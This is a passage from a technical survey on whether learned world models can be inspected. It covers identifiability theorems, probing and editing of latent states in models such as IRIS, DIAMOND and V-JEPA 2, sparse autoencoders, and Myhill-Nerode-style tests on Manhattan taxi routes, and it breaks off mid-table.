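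The ε-transducer is also unique. Every predictive model of an interface reduces to it by bisimulation, so two people who derive it correctly will get the same states, apart from their names. That makes it attractive for inspection, but its states describe what an agent could know, not what is physically there, and their names have to come from outside the mathematics.

Generalised transducers can be even smaller. A hypothetical box has four settings and two buttons. A user picks a setting and presses one button, which turns a lamp red or green and then resets the box to setting D.

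| Setting | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Green |
| B | Green | Red |
| C | Red | Red |
| D | Green | Green |

An ordinary transducer needs four states for this. But if red counts as 1 and green as 0, the forecast for setting C equals the forecast for A plus the forecast for B minus the forecast for D, whichever button is pressed. Three states are therefore enough if the model can store C as a weighted sum of A, B and D, with weights 1, 1 and −1. These weights add up to 1, but a probability cannot be −1, so nobody can sample a sequence of states from such a model or say which state it is in.

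Rosas and colleagues report that, if negative weights are allowed, linear algebra can always remove the redundant states from a finite model, and that practical algorithms exist for doing so. They conclude that there is a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, and that no single world model is best for every purpose. A developer who selects for size alone, to make verification easier, could therefore end up with a model that people cannot read. The result covers only models that reproduce an interface exactly, and they leave approximate models for later work.

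### Running a model backwards

If a test ends badly, investigators may want to start from the bad state and work back to its cause. Rosas and colleagues call a transducer reversible if a second set of step probabilities, applied from the last state to the first, reproduces the same runs with the same probabilities. This works exactly when, for every step τ,

p(s_τ | s_{τ+1}, all actions) = p(s_τ | s_{τ+1}, a_τ)

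Given the state after a step and the action taken during it, the other actions must give no further information about the state before the step.

The mopping robot fails this test. Suppose the floor starts dry and only the mop can wet it. After the robot mops, the present state and the latest action don't determine whether the floor was already wet, because that depends on whether the robot had mopped earlier. Shuffling a deck that started in a known order fails for the same reason.

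A model passes if the next state and the action always determine the previous state, as they do when the robot only moves cards between the top and the bottom. Models without actions also pass. For an irreversible model, investigators who have a full log of actions and outcomes can still calculate how probable each starting state was, which can identify dangerous starting conditions.

### When data can settle the variables

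Statisticians call a class of models identifiable if any two models in it that give the same distribution of data are the same model. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that this is too strict for world models, because swapping the labels of two blocks on a table changes nothing important. They instead ask for identifiability up to a set of harmless changes, which they specify separately for each part of the model.

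Without further assumptions, a learner given only unlabelled observations cannot identify the independent factors that generated them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If there are two or more such factors, they can be scrambled in infinitely many ways into new factors, each of which depends on all the originals, without changing their joint distribution.

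The simplest case uses bell curves. Let w be the wetness of a floor and l the robot's load, both independent and scaled to a standard normal distribution. Then

(w + l)/√2 and (w − l)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. A model built on these two mixtures can generate exactly the same observations as a model built on wetness and load. More data does not help, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with an infinite amount.

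Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. They note that the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

Later theorems specify such structure, and they differ in how much ambiguity they leave:

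| Recovery up to | What an inspector looking for wetness would find |
|---|---|
| Order and sign | One coordinate is wetness. Someone has to work out which, and whether up means wetter |
| Order and a one-dimensional distortion of each variable | One coordinate tracks wetness, on an unknown and possibly uneven scale |
| Rotation | Wetness is a weighted sum of the coordinates, with unknown weights |
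| Any invertible map | The information is there, possibly in no readable form |

### Recovery proofs for latent world models

Several proofs from 2026 concern joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These models learn to predict the latent state of the next moment and never reconstruct the image itself. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a version whose training pulls the latent states of successive moments together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. They assume that the world's true variables z are independent and Gaussian and change according to

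z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly things change. They prove that training reaches its minimum loss only if the latent state is a rotation (or reflection) of z.

The reason is that nonlinear distortions of the true variables are less predictable. A linear function of the variables has correlation ρ from one moment to the next, while a quadratic component has ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.729, so any nonlinearity in the encoder raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove that only Gaussian variables give this guarantee within the class of worlds they study.

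The theorem tolerates imperfect training. If the loss is δ above its minimum and the covariance of the latent states is within ε of the ideal, the mean squared recovery error is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.99, D is about 50 times δ, so slowly changing worlds need very accurate training.

The assumptions about the world are harder to meet. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm and measured recovery by R², which is 1 when a linear map fits perfectly. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process above, R² reached 0.95. When the images came from a robot policy pursuing goals, total R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem for inspection because recordings of working systems mostly show goal-directed behaviour. Klindt and colleagues recommend using data closer to random exploration, but concede that observations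 alone cannot establish whether the world's variables are Gaussian.

Their theorem does not cover the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add these in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, for worlds in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus noise. They prove that both the state and the effects of actions can be recovered, up to a single rotation. The proof requires that the true variables be more predictable than any non-linear distortion of them, and that the recorded actions vary even when the state is the same.

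The requirement that actions vary applies to the mop. If the robot always mopped in the same situations, the data cannot separate the effect of mopping from the effect of the situation. With only a little variation, recovery is possible in principle but sensitive to small errors. Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose excess error on the recorded behaviour is δ and whose error on more varied actions is δ/σ², where σ is the size of the random variation in the recorded actions. At σ = 0.1, the second error is a hundred times the first. In experiments without random variation, forecasts were accurate for the recorded behaviour but badly wrong for other actions.

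When the variables are recovered only up to a rotation, each coordinate may still mix several of them, so an inspector can't read wetness off any one coordinate. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation based on which observations each latent variable affects. Suppose wetness affects stopping distance and the shine of the floor, while load affects stopping distance and battery drain. There are then four links between variables and observations. If a rotation mixes the two variables, each mixture generally affects all three observations, giving six links. Choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the original variables up to order and sign.

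The proof assumes that every variable affects a different set of observations and that effects never cancel exactly. If wetness and tyre wear both affected stopping distance and nothing else, the method could not separate them. The method works on models that are already trained, so an inspector could apply it even if the developer had not planned for it, provided that training had recovered the variables up to a rotation.

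*IADD-TR* (2026) treats an agent's actions as interventions and proves that the underlying variables can be recovered, up to their order and a one-dimensional distortion of each, given suitable data on moments without any action and enough variety in the situations recorded. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on sparse mechanisms, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, and takes its guarantee from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) aligns one block of the latent state with known physical quantities and recovers that block up to a linear map and a constant shift. Where recordings lack action labels, *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that a learner can recover the hidden actions if the demonstrators behave differently enough.

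Identifying causal structure requires further assumptions, because passive data generally determine a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences. For instance, the chain "rain wets the floor, and the wet floor causes slips" implies the same independences as the chain with both arrows reversed. Kori and Russo add that a forecast conditioned on an action describes the action's effect only if the recorded actions were random or no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome.

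### Text models that bypass their own state

All these proofs assume that forecasts pass through the latent state. World models based on language models often break that assumption. They may write a summary of the situation and then forecast with access to both the summary and the full history.

*Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can forecast perfectly even when its summary of the history contains no information. The summary can be a constant, such as the word "floor", if the model forecasts from the history alone. An inspector who reads the summaries of such a model may be reading text that plays no part in its predictions.

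The remedy is strict latent mediation, in which the model computes a state from the history and then loses access to the history. It computes the next state from the current state and the action, then forecasts the next observation from that next state and the action. If two histories produce the same state but require different forecasts, the model must get at least one wrong. Perfect forecasts therefore show that the state contains everything needed to predict the next observation.

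That argument works only if the encoder is deterministic. Suppose the chance of overshooting on a wet floor is 20%. When the floor is wet, the encoder writes "will overshoot" at random 20% of the time and "will stop" the other 80%, and the forecast repeats what it wrote. Averaged over the random choice, the forecast is exactly right, but neither sentence records that the floor is wet. Gao and colleagues train with random states but evaluate with deterministic ones.

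They tested the idea on TextWorld and ScienceWorld, two families of text games where they could look up the true state. The models wrote their states as lists of facts, and the score was F1, which combines the share of written facts that are correct with the share of needed facts that are present, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the cleanest comparison, which used a 32-billion-parameter model on the harder TextWorld cases, the strict and leaky versions forecast about equally well (0.706 and 0.693), but the strict version's states scored 0.531 and the leaky version's scored 0.425. After nine simulated steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.210 for the strict version and 0.106 for the leaky one.

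Strict mediation improves the states, but even the improved states contain many errors and omissions. The researchers also restricted the models to a vocabulary of facts from the game simulators, so people had already chosen the variables in these tests. The method doesn't require such a vocabulary, and none may exist for a factory or a hospital. Without one, a model could meet the strict requirement with states written in a code that people can't read.

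### Almost any network fits almost any algorithm

An inspector with access to a network's internals can examine more than its forecasts and test whether it carries out a particular algorithm, using causal abstraction as the criterion. The inspector first chooses an alignment map. This invertible function rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates and assigns a group of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm.

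Interchange intervention accuracy measures the fit between the network and the algorithm. Each trial runs the network on two inputs, say a wet floor with a light load and a dry floor with a heavy one. It then repeats the wet-floor run, but replaces the coordinates assigned to "wetness" with their values from the dry-floor run and translates the result back into activations before the network computes its output. The trial also makes the same swap in the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

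A high score may be no evidence that the network has a variable for wetness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce every output. Roughly speaking, the activations still contain the whole input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself.

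With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. They reached 100% in randomly initialised language models on a task that involves completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom handed the ticket to" with the right name.

One reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues note that the triviality does not arise with linear maps, which most earlier studies used. But they also describe a dilemma. Some networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly, so linear maps can miss variables the network encodes, while unrestricted maps can find variables it does not. The theorems on JEPAs help a little, because where their assumptions hold, the latent state is a rotation of the true variables and a linear map is enough.

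Another reply is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on inputs of a different kind. This detects a map that has memorised its examples. But a map that has learned the algorithm would also generalise, so the map's complexity must still be limited. A sensible control is to fit the same class of maps to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as training proceeds, which suggests that the map's complexity is informative even when its score is not.

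### Variables that two models must share

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, approach the problem from the other side in *Natural Latents* (2025). They ask when a variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the variables in another, however differently the two are built. Their result assumes that both models give the same probabilities for the observations and that the observations divide into agreed parts. With two parts, X₁ and X₂, there are two conditions:

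- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

If a variable Λ in one model satisfies redundancy and a variable M in the other satisfies mediation, then Λ is a function of M. This is because Λ can be read from either part, so it is information the parts share, and everything they share passes through M. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. If both models have a natural latent for the same parts, each latent can be translated into the other. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further constraints, no weaker conditions guarantee translation.

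The theorem tolerates approximation. Let H(Λ | M) be the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once M is known. If X₁ and X₂ still share ε₀ bits of information given M, and knowing X₁ or X₂ alone leaves ε₁ or ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then

H(Λ | M) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂

Suppose the delivery robot's floor stays wet or dry all day, X₁ is the record of the morning's overshoots, and X₂ is the record of the afternoon's. If floors are wet on 5% of days, the initial uncertainty about wetness is 0.286 bits. With five runs in each half of the day, each record alone leaves 0.137 bits of uncertainty. Even with perfect mediation, the bound is then 0.275 bits, which is so close to the initial uncertainty that it guarantees almost nothing. With fifty runs in each half, each record leaves about 0.0005 bits and the bound falls to about 0.001 bits.

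A strictly mediated world model with perfect forecasts satisfies the mediation condition, because its latent state at midday is the only link between morning and afternoon. With fifty runs in each half, that state must encode the floor's wetness almost completely, even if nobody designed it to. This is the most encouraging result for inspection in this body of theory, because it shows that a particular variable must be present, and does so without assuming Gaussian worlds or sparse mechanisms.

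The theorem has limits that matter for safety. It guarantees that a translation exists but not that it is simple, so an inspector searching for one again faces the problem of overly powerful maps. A fault that leaves a trace in only one place, such as a crack in a single brake disc, fails the redundancy condition. Rare hazards also add very little to a bound measured in bits, because bits measure average uncertainty. A hazard present on one day in 20,000 carries about 0.0008 bits, so a model could omit it and still satisfy a bound of 0.001 bits.

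## Experiments that read and change the internal states of trained models

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves. They then trained classifiers to work out from the network's internal activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear classifiers did poorly, but non-linear ones did well. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear classifiers also work if discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of "black" or "white".

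### How to read and edit a latent state

Researchers now use much the same procedure on world models. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the delivery robot's trained model keeps track of wetness.

1. The auditor runs the model on many recorded situations and saves each latent state z together with the measured wetness v. Somebody has to have measured v, which is why most studies use simulators and games.
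2. The auditor trains a probe, a small model that predicts v from z. The simplest is linear, v̂ = w·z + b, where w is a list of trained weights. The usual score is R² on situations the probe has not met. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for anything worse.
3. The auditor trains the same probe on controls, such as shuffled labels, an untrained copy of the model, or the raw camera images.
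4. The auditor changes the latent state along the probe's direction, z′ = z + α·w/‖w‖, where α is the length of the push. The model then forecasts from z′, and the auditor compares the result with the forecast from z.
5. The auditor repeats the edit with a random direction of the same length, or with an edit meant for a different object.

| Result | What it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
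| The probe reads wetness well, and the controls fail | The latent state contains information about wetness | The forecasts ignore it |
| The probe fails | This probe cannot read wetness at this point in the network | Wetness is there in another form or another layer |
| The edit lengthens the forecast stopping distance, and random edits do not | The forecasts depend on this direction | The direction also carries something else, such as the robot's load |
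| The edit changes nothing | The forecasts do not depend on this direction alone | The model spreads wetness over many directions |

A latent state can contain information that doesn't affect any forecast. Training a model to reconstruct camera images encourages it to encode the shine of the floor, even if its rule for predicting motion never uses that information. More powerful probes miss less, but the non-linear representation dilemma makes their positive results harder to trust.

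### Probes and edits in Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied the procedure to two models that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame with a diffusion network, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the game's memory. For Breakout, the R² scores at the best layer were:

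| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, non-linear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, non-linear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

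We learn almost nothing about the models from the near-perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score, because both can already be read from raw pixels. The ball is more informative, because its position is much easier to read from either model than from the pixels. In IRIS, though, most of this improvement comes before any forecasting. The part that turns images into symbols already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. In Pong, whose images are simpler, linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

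The raw-pixel result also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing. The ball is visible on the screen, yet the probe scored −1.31. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while a non-linear probe scored 0.91. An auditor who tried only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the layer didn't encode that position.

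Part of the gap between the models and the controls may come from the probes. With shuffled labels, the probes scored about −0.5, whereas a probe that always guessed the average would score about 0, so they were evidently fitting noise in their training data.

Zhang then pushed the activations in the middle of IRIS along the probe directions for Breakout. Longer pushes changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these variables. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because Zhang did not compare the edits with random ones, and a longer push in almost any direction would probably change the forecast more. Zhang also measured only how much the forecast changed, not whether the ball moved to where the edit had put it. The comparison between variables is more useful because it shows that the model was more sensitive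 to some directions than to others. At the same length of push, the paddle direction changed the forecasts about 16 times as much as the ball directions did.

### Positions are easier to recover than velocities

Whether a robot will stop at a line depends on both its position and its speed. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested whether DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM keep information about both. The tests used simulations of a pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart, and a jointed arm that reaches for a target. Some versions of each model learned from images, and others received the simulator's exact state, including velocities.

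Their probes were non-linear, and they reported a normalised decoding error:

error = 100% × (probe's average error) / (average error of a probe trained on shuffled targets)

A perfect probe scores 0%, and a probe that has learned nothing scores about 100%. The probes scored 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities. Velocity scores were much worse for models trained on images than for models trained on exact states.

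The likely reason is that a single image contains no velocity, so the model has to infer it by comparing frames. On the cart-pole task, TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three frames at a time. With only one, their velocity error rose from about 10% to about 130%. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocity along with the image, the error fell to 1–2%. This is a good check on the probe, because its accuracy depended on whether the model had been given velocity information.

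The models' prediction errors were also larger at high speeds. A single average score would hide this, and safety specifications are often about high-speed states.

Even a perfect probe score leaves the model's dynamics untested. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with the cart-pole simulator itself as the planner's world model. They kept the encoding exact and added noise to the transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, with R² = 1, while the planner got worse at the task. To catch such faults they propose latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model predicts H steps ahead using only its own latent states, and the tester compares the result ẑ_H with the latent state z_H that the encoder computes from the real observations:

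LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

On cart-pole, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% over ten steps when trained on exact states and 29.6% when trained on images. Adding the true velocity raised the image-trained version's score to 80.8%. The same addition lowered DreamerV3's score from 63.8% to 37.9%, so missing velocity is only part of the problem.

TD-MPC2 nevertheless controlled the cart-pole well from images. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the latent dynamics alone. Performance on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks dropped sharply, so the other parts had been compensating for poor dynamics. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and LRC were uncorrelated. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its world model is accurate.

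Their definition of a faithful model requires the latent state to distinguish every state of the environment, whereas a bisimulation may merge states that make no difference to the specified outcomes. A model can therefore fail their test and still be adequate for a particular safety specification. But the tasks were simple and deterministic, and a verifier that had to bound a cart's stopping distance would need the cart's velocity.

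### Motion spread over dozens of directions

The edit in step 4 assumes that a variable lies along one direction in the model's activation space. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that an object's direction of motion is not encoded this way. They studied encoders from two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, using generated videos of a rolling ball. The ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion became readable only about a third of the way through the network.

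To count how many directions carried that information, they trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. Probes for direction of motion reached chance after roughly 40 to 50 rounds at that depth and up to 80 near the output.

Edits gave a matching result. Editing the internal state along a single probe's direction left the decoded direction of motion more than 80° from the target on average, close to the 90° expected from random guesses. Editing along all the probe directions together brought the error below 0.5°. An auditor who had tried only one direction could easily have concluded that the variable had no effect. Both errors were measured on the direction decoded by a probe after the edit, so they do not establish that a forecast of the ball's path would change.

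Joseph and colleagues also asked whether the networks use direction of motion to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes. A conventional physics simulator would use the same variables to represent motion and to judge whether an event is possible. In these networks, the activations for direction and for the judgement were nearly perpendicular, at an average angle of 69°. However, both depend on some of the same computation. When the researchers suppressed attention between nearby patches and moments in the layers where both first become readable, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed.

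Finding a variable for motion in a model does not show that every physical judgement the model makes depends on it, so an auditor has to test each causal dependence separately.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports much simpler control, over plausibility judgements in a smaller model, VideoMAE-base. Alam trained a probe to separate possible from impossible videos, and it reached 70.1% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 50% for chance. Adding the probe's weight vector to that layer's activations, with steering strength α = 5, raised the estimated probability that a test video was impossible to 1.0, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

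Most of this follows from the algebra. The judgement that Alam measured was the probe's own output. The probe averages the activations over all patches to get f and computes a score w·f + b, which it converts to a probability. The edit adds α·w/‖w‖ to every patch, so the new score is

w·(f + α·w/‖w‖) + b = w·f + b + α‖w‖

The score rises by α‖w‖ whatever the video contains, so a large enough α must change every judgement to "impossible". Edits to layers after the probed one could not have affected it, because the network computes the probed layer first. Alam found that these later edits had no effect, but took this as a sign that the physics sits in the earlier layers.

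The edits to earlier layers are somewhat better evidence, since they still changed the judgement after further processing. None of the results shows that an edit changes the events VideoMAE predicts. Showing that would require a measurement that doesn't rely on the probe, such as a reconstructed video, which Alam leaves for future work.

### Edits that redirect a whole forecast

A safety auditor mainly wants to know whether editing a variable leads the model to predict the right future. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests this in a simulated world where two discs bounce off each other and the walls. A recurrent model summarises the world in a latent state of 192 numbers, which it updates at each time step. The test edits those numbers once to change one component of one disc's velocity. The model then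 forecasts twelve steps on its own, including collisions.

They first computed the latent state with the original velocity, z_F, and with the changed velocity, z_CF, for 1,024 cases. A standard decomposition of the differences z_CF − z_F gave the r directions that account for most of them, which form the columns of a matrix U_r. They then fitted a linear rule that takes the present positions and velocities and the requested change, and returns r coefficients c. The edit is

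z* = z_F + U_r·c

The rule does not use z_CF for the case under test, so it cannot copy the answer. Liu and Chen tried values of r from 1 to 32 on three trained models, and four directions was the smallest number tried that met their criteria. Without changing the procedure further, they then applied it to three newly trained models. Two passed with and without collisions. The third passed with collisions, but without them only 71% of its cases met the criteria.

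The controls make this the strongest causal evidence among these studies. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended future in any of the three new models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or moment also failed. When Liu and Chen tried to change both velocity components of a disc, a rule fitted only on single changes succeeded in about 90% of cases.

For position edits, by contrast, the forecast after the intended edit was close enough to the correct future to pass in all three development models, but so were the forecasts after a random edit and after no edit. The criterion was evidently too loose to detect position shifts this small, and without these two controls the researchers might have reported a success.

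The study has three limits that matter to an auditor. The model's training data included trajectories with changed velocities, which an ordinary model's data might lack. The method also needs a way to compute the latent state for the changed situation. Finally, the observations were numbers rather than images.

Four directions are enough to insert the edit, but they do not give a four-number description of the world, because only about 2–3% of the edit's one-step effect stays within them. In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same researchers tracked where the rest goes by computing the model's Jacobian at each step. This matrix describes how small changes in the current state alter the next one. Multiplying the four original directions by these matrices gives four new directions at every step.

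After one step, the original directions contained between 0.8% and 13.7% of the change in the latent state, depending on the model, while the updated ones contained 87–97%. The figures were similar after twelve steps. The updated directions also preserved most of the edit's effect on the forecast. Chen and Liu found the same pattern in an LSTM, which has a different recurrent design, but in that test they built the initial edit with access to z_CF.

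A label can therefore go out of date within a single step. An auditor who finds four directions for velocity cannot follow the edit by watching those four. However, Liu and Chen could reuse the original directions unchanged to make new edits up to two steps earlier or later.

### One set of tools for different models

DreamerV3, IRIS and V-JEPA 2 have such different designs that researchers usually rewrite their probing code for each one. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, open-source software meant to avoid this. A developer connects a model by supplying four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, create a starting state and sample a latent state. The developer also declares which optional parts the model has, such as an image decoder or a reward predictor. Analyses skip any part the model lacks.

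The software can then record any named activation at any time step, or overwrite it and replay the forecast. It includes probes, patching (replacing an activation with one from another run) and tools for breaking activations into features. Challagundla and colleagues list nine models that the software can connect to, including TD-MPC2, IRIS, I-JEPA and three versions of Dreamer. On I-JEPA, attaching the software without using it added about 12% to the time per step, while recording everything made each step nearly seven times slower. An operator could therefore keep the software attached to a running system but would do full recordings offline.

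The only in-depth demonstration so far is on I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of still images. It compared the image patches that received the most attention from the network with those that most affected its prediction by another measure. The two rankings were essentially unrelated in three of the four layers, which is a useful warning against reading attention maps as explanations. But I-JEPA takes no actions and has no reward predictor, so the demonstration provides little evidence about replaying an edited forecast under different actions, which a robot's auditor would need to do.

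Challagundla and colleagues call the software an alpha version. Some of the connections rebuild a published design instead of loading the original trained model, and studies across several kinds of model are still under way. Shared code also doesn't solve the harder problem of knowing what to probe for and getting labeled data. To probe for wetness, an auditor still has to think of collecting recordings labeled for wetness.

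### Looking for variables without naming them first

Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to get around that. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends them for discovering unknowns, gives the basic design. An encoder turns an activation into a long list of features, with only a few allowed to be non-zero at once, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list. In a common version, for an activation x,

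f = TopK(ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)),  x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero, TopK keeps the k largest, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible without using labels. A person then tries to name a feature by looking at the situations in which it is most active.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to V-JEPA 2's activations on 5,000 first-person clips of people handling objects. The autoencoder expanded 1,024 numbers into 16,384 features, of which at most 32 could be active for each patch of video. A simple classifier was slightly better at detecting that an object was changing when it used these features instead of the original activations.

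Naming the features was harder. Tjitrahardja examined the ten that rose most around the moment when an object began to change, using five clips for each. Tjitrahardja tentatively described five of them, for example as a hand shifting its grip on an object, but the other five remained ambiguous. Ten features that fell around that moment received no specific description. Tjitrahardja did not edit the features, so the method cannot show whether V-JEPA 2 uses any of them. This step also relied on human labels, because Tjitrahardja chose which features to examine using annotations of when each change began.

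In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined three driving models. They grouped features into blocks so that one unit could represent something with several dimensions, and let neighbouring parts of the image share information. To find out what the units represented, they compared the units with 300 annotated road images containing cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. Some units matched these categories well. Editing selected blocks also prevented simulated collisions in two scenes, but the researchers had picked both scenes from the data they used for fitting, so this is closer to an illustration than a test.

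Their reconstruction scores are more informative. In one of two data sets, the new method recovered 67% of the variance in the activations but only 46% of the variance in how they changed from one observation to the next. The features an auditor would read therefore miss more than half of the variation in these changes, which matter most in a world model.

Another option is to make the latent state itself easier to read. Zheng and colleagues compared their method for separating mixed variables with three standard statistical techniques that also need no labels. The standard techniques left the variables almost as mixed as before, while theirs did as well as a method given the true values. *LpWM* (2026) builds sparsity into the world model during training. The set of active features indicates the type of motion, and the sizes of those features give the state within it. This pattern might help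 an auditor assess granularity, since it separates discrete modes from continuous quantities.

All these methods can list only what a latent state contains. If the delivery robot's encoder represents wet and dry floors identically, no feature will respond to wetness, and the list will not show that it is missing. A rare variable can also be present in the latent state but missing from the list. When only 5% of recordings show a wet floor, an autoencoder loses little accuracy by omitting wetness, and Tjitrahardja's autoencoder left 29% of the variance unexplained.

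## Tests of which situations and causes a model distinguishes

An auditor who cannot access or interpret a model's internals can still test it from outside. The model's forecasts can reveal which histories it treats as the same, which the auditor needs to know to detect a merged floor. They do not reveal how the model stores its state, as the card deck example showed.

### Histories with the same future

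The basic criterion comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s about deterministic finite automata, which have finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest automaton for a given set of legal sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. For example, two taxi routes that end at the same corner must have the same legal onward routes.

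*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test models that generate sequences. Earlier tests checked whether a model's next move was legal, which is weak evidence, as a simple game shows. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model with only one state, which picks a column at random whatever the position, moves legally in more than 99% of positions. Every sequence of up to 990 moves is legal both on an empty board and on one with ten discs in the first column. The shortest sequence that distinguishes the two boards is 991 discs into the first column, which is legal only on the empty board.

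Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. The distinction test takes two histories, s₁ and s₂, that lead to different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are legal after s₁ but become illegal after s₂ at their last move, and let L(s) be the set of continuations the model accepts after s. Distinction recall is the share of B that the model gets right:

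|B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|

The random disc-dropper scores 0 because it accepts everything after both histories. The merged robot model would pass the compression test and fail the distinction test.

A generative model gives almost every continuation some probability, so the tests need a threshold. In the main experiments, the model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 0.01. An overshoot on a dry floor has a probability of 0.001, so it counts as impossible under this rule. An auditor looking for rare hazards would need a much lower threshold.

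### The Manhattan taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi trips into sequences that give an origin, a destination and compass directions. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state pairs the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The researchers trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route. The last three columns show the share of valid rides when they replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

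| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
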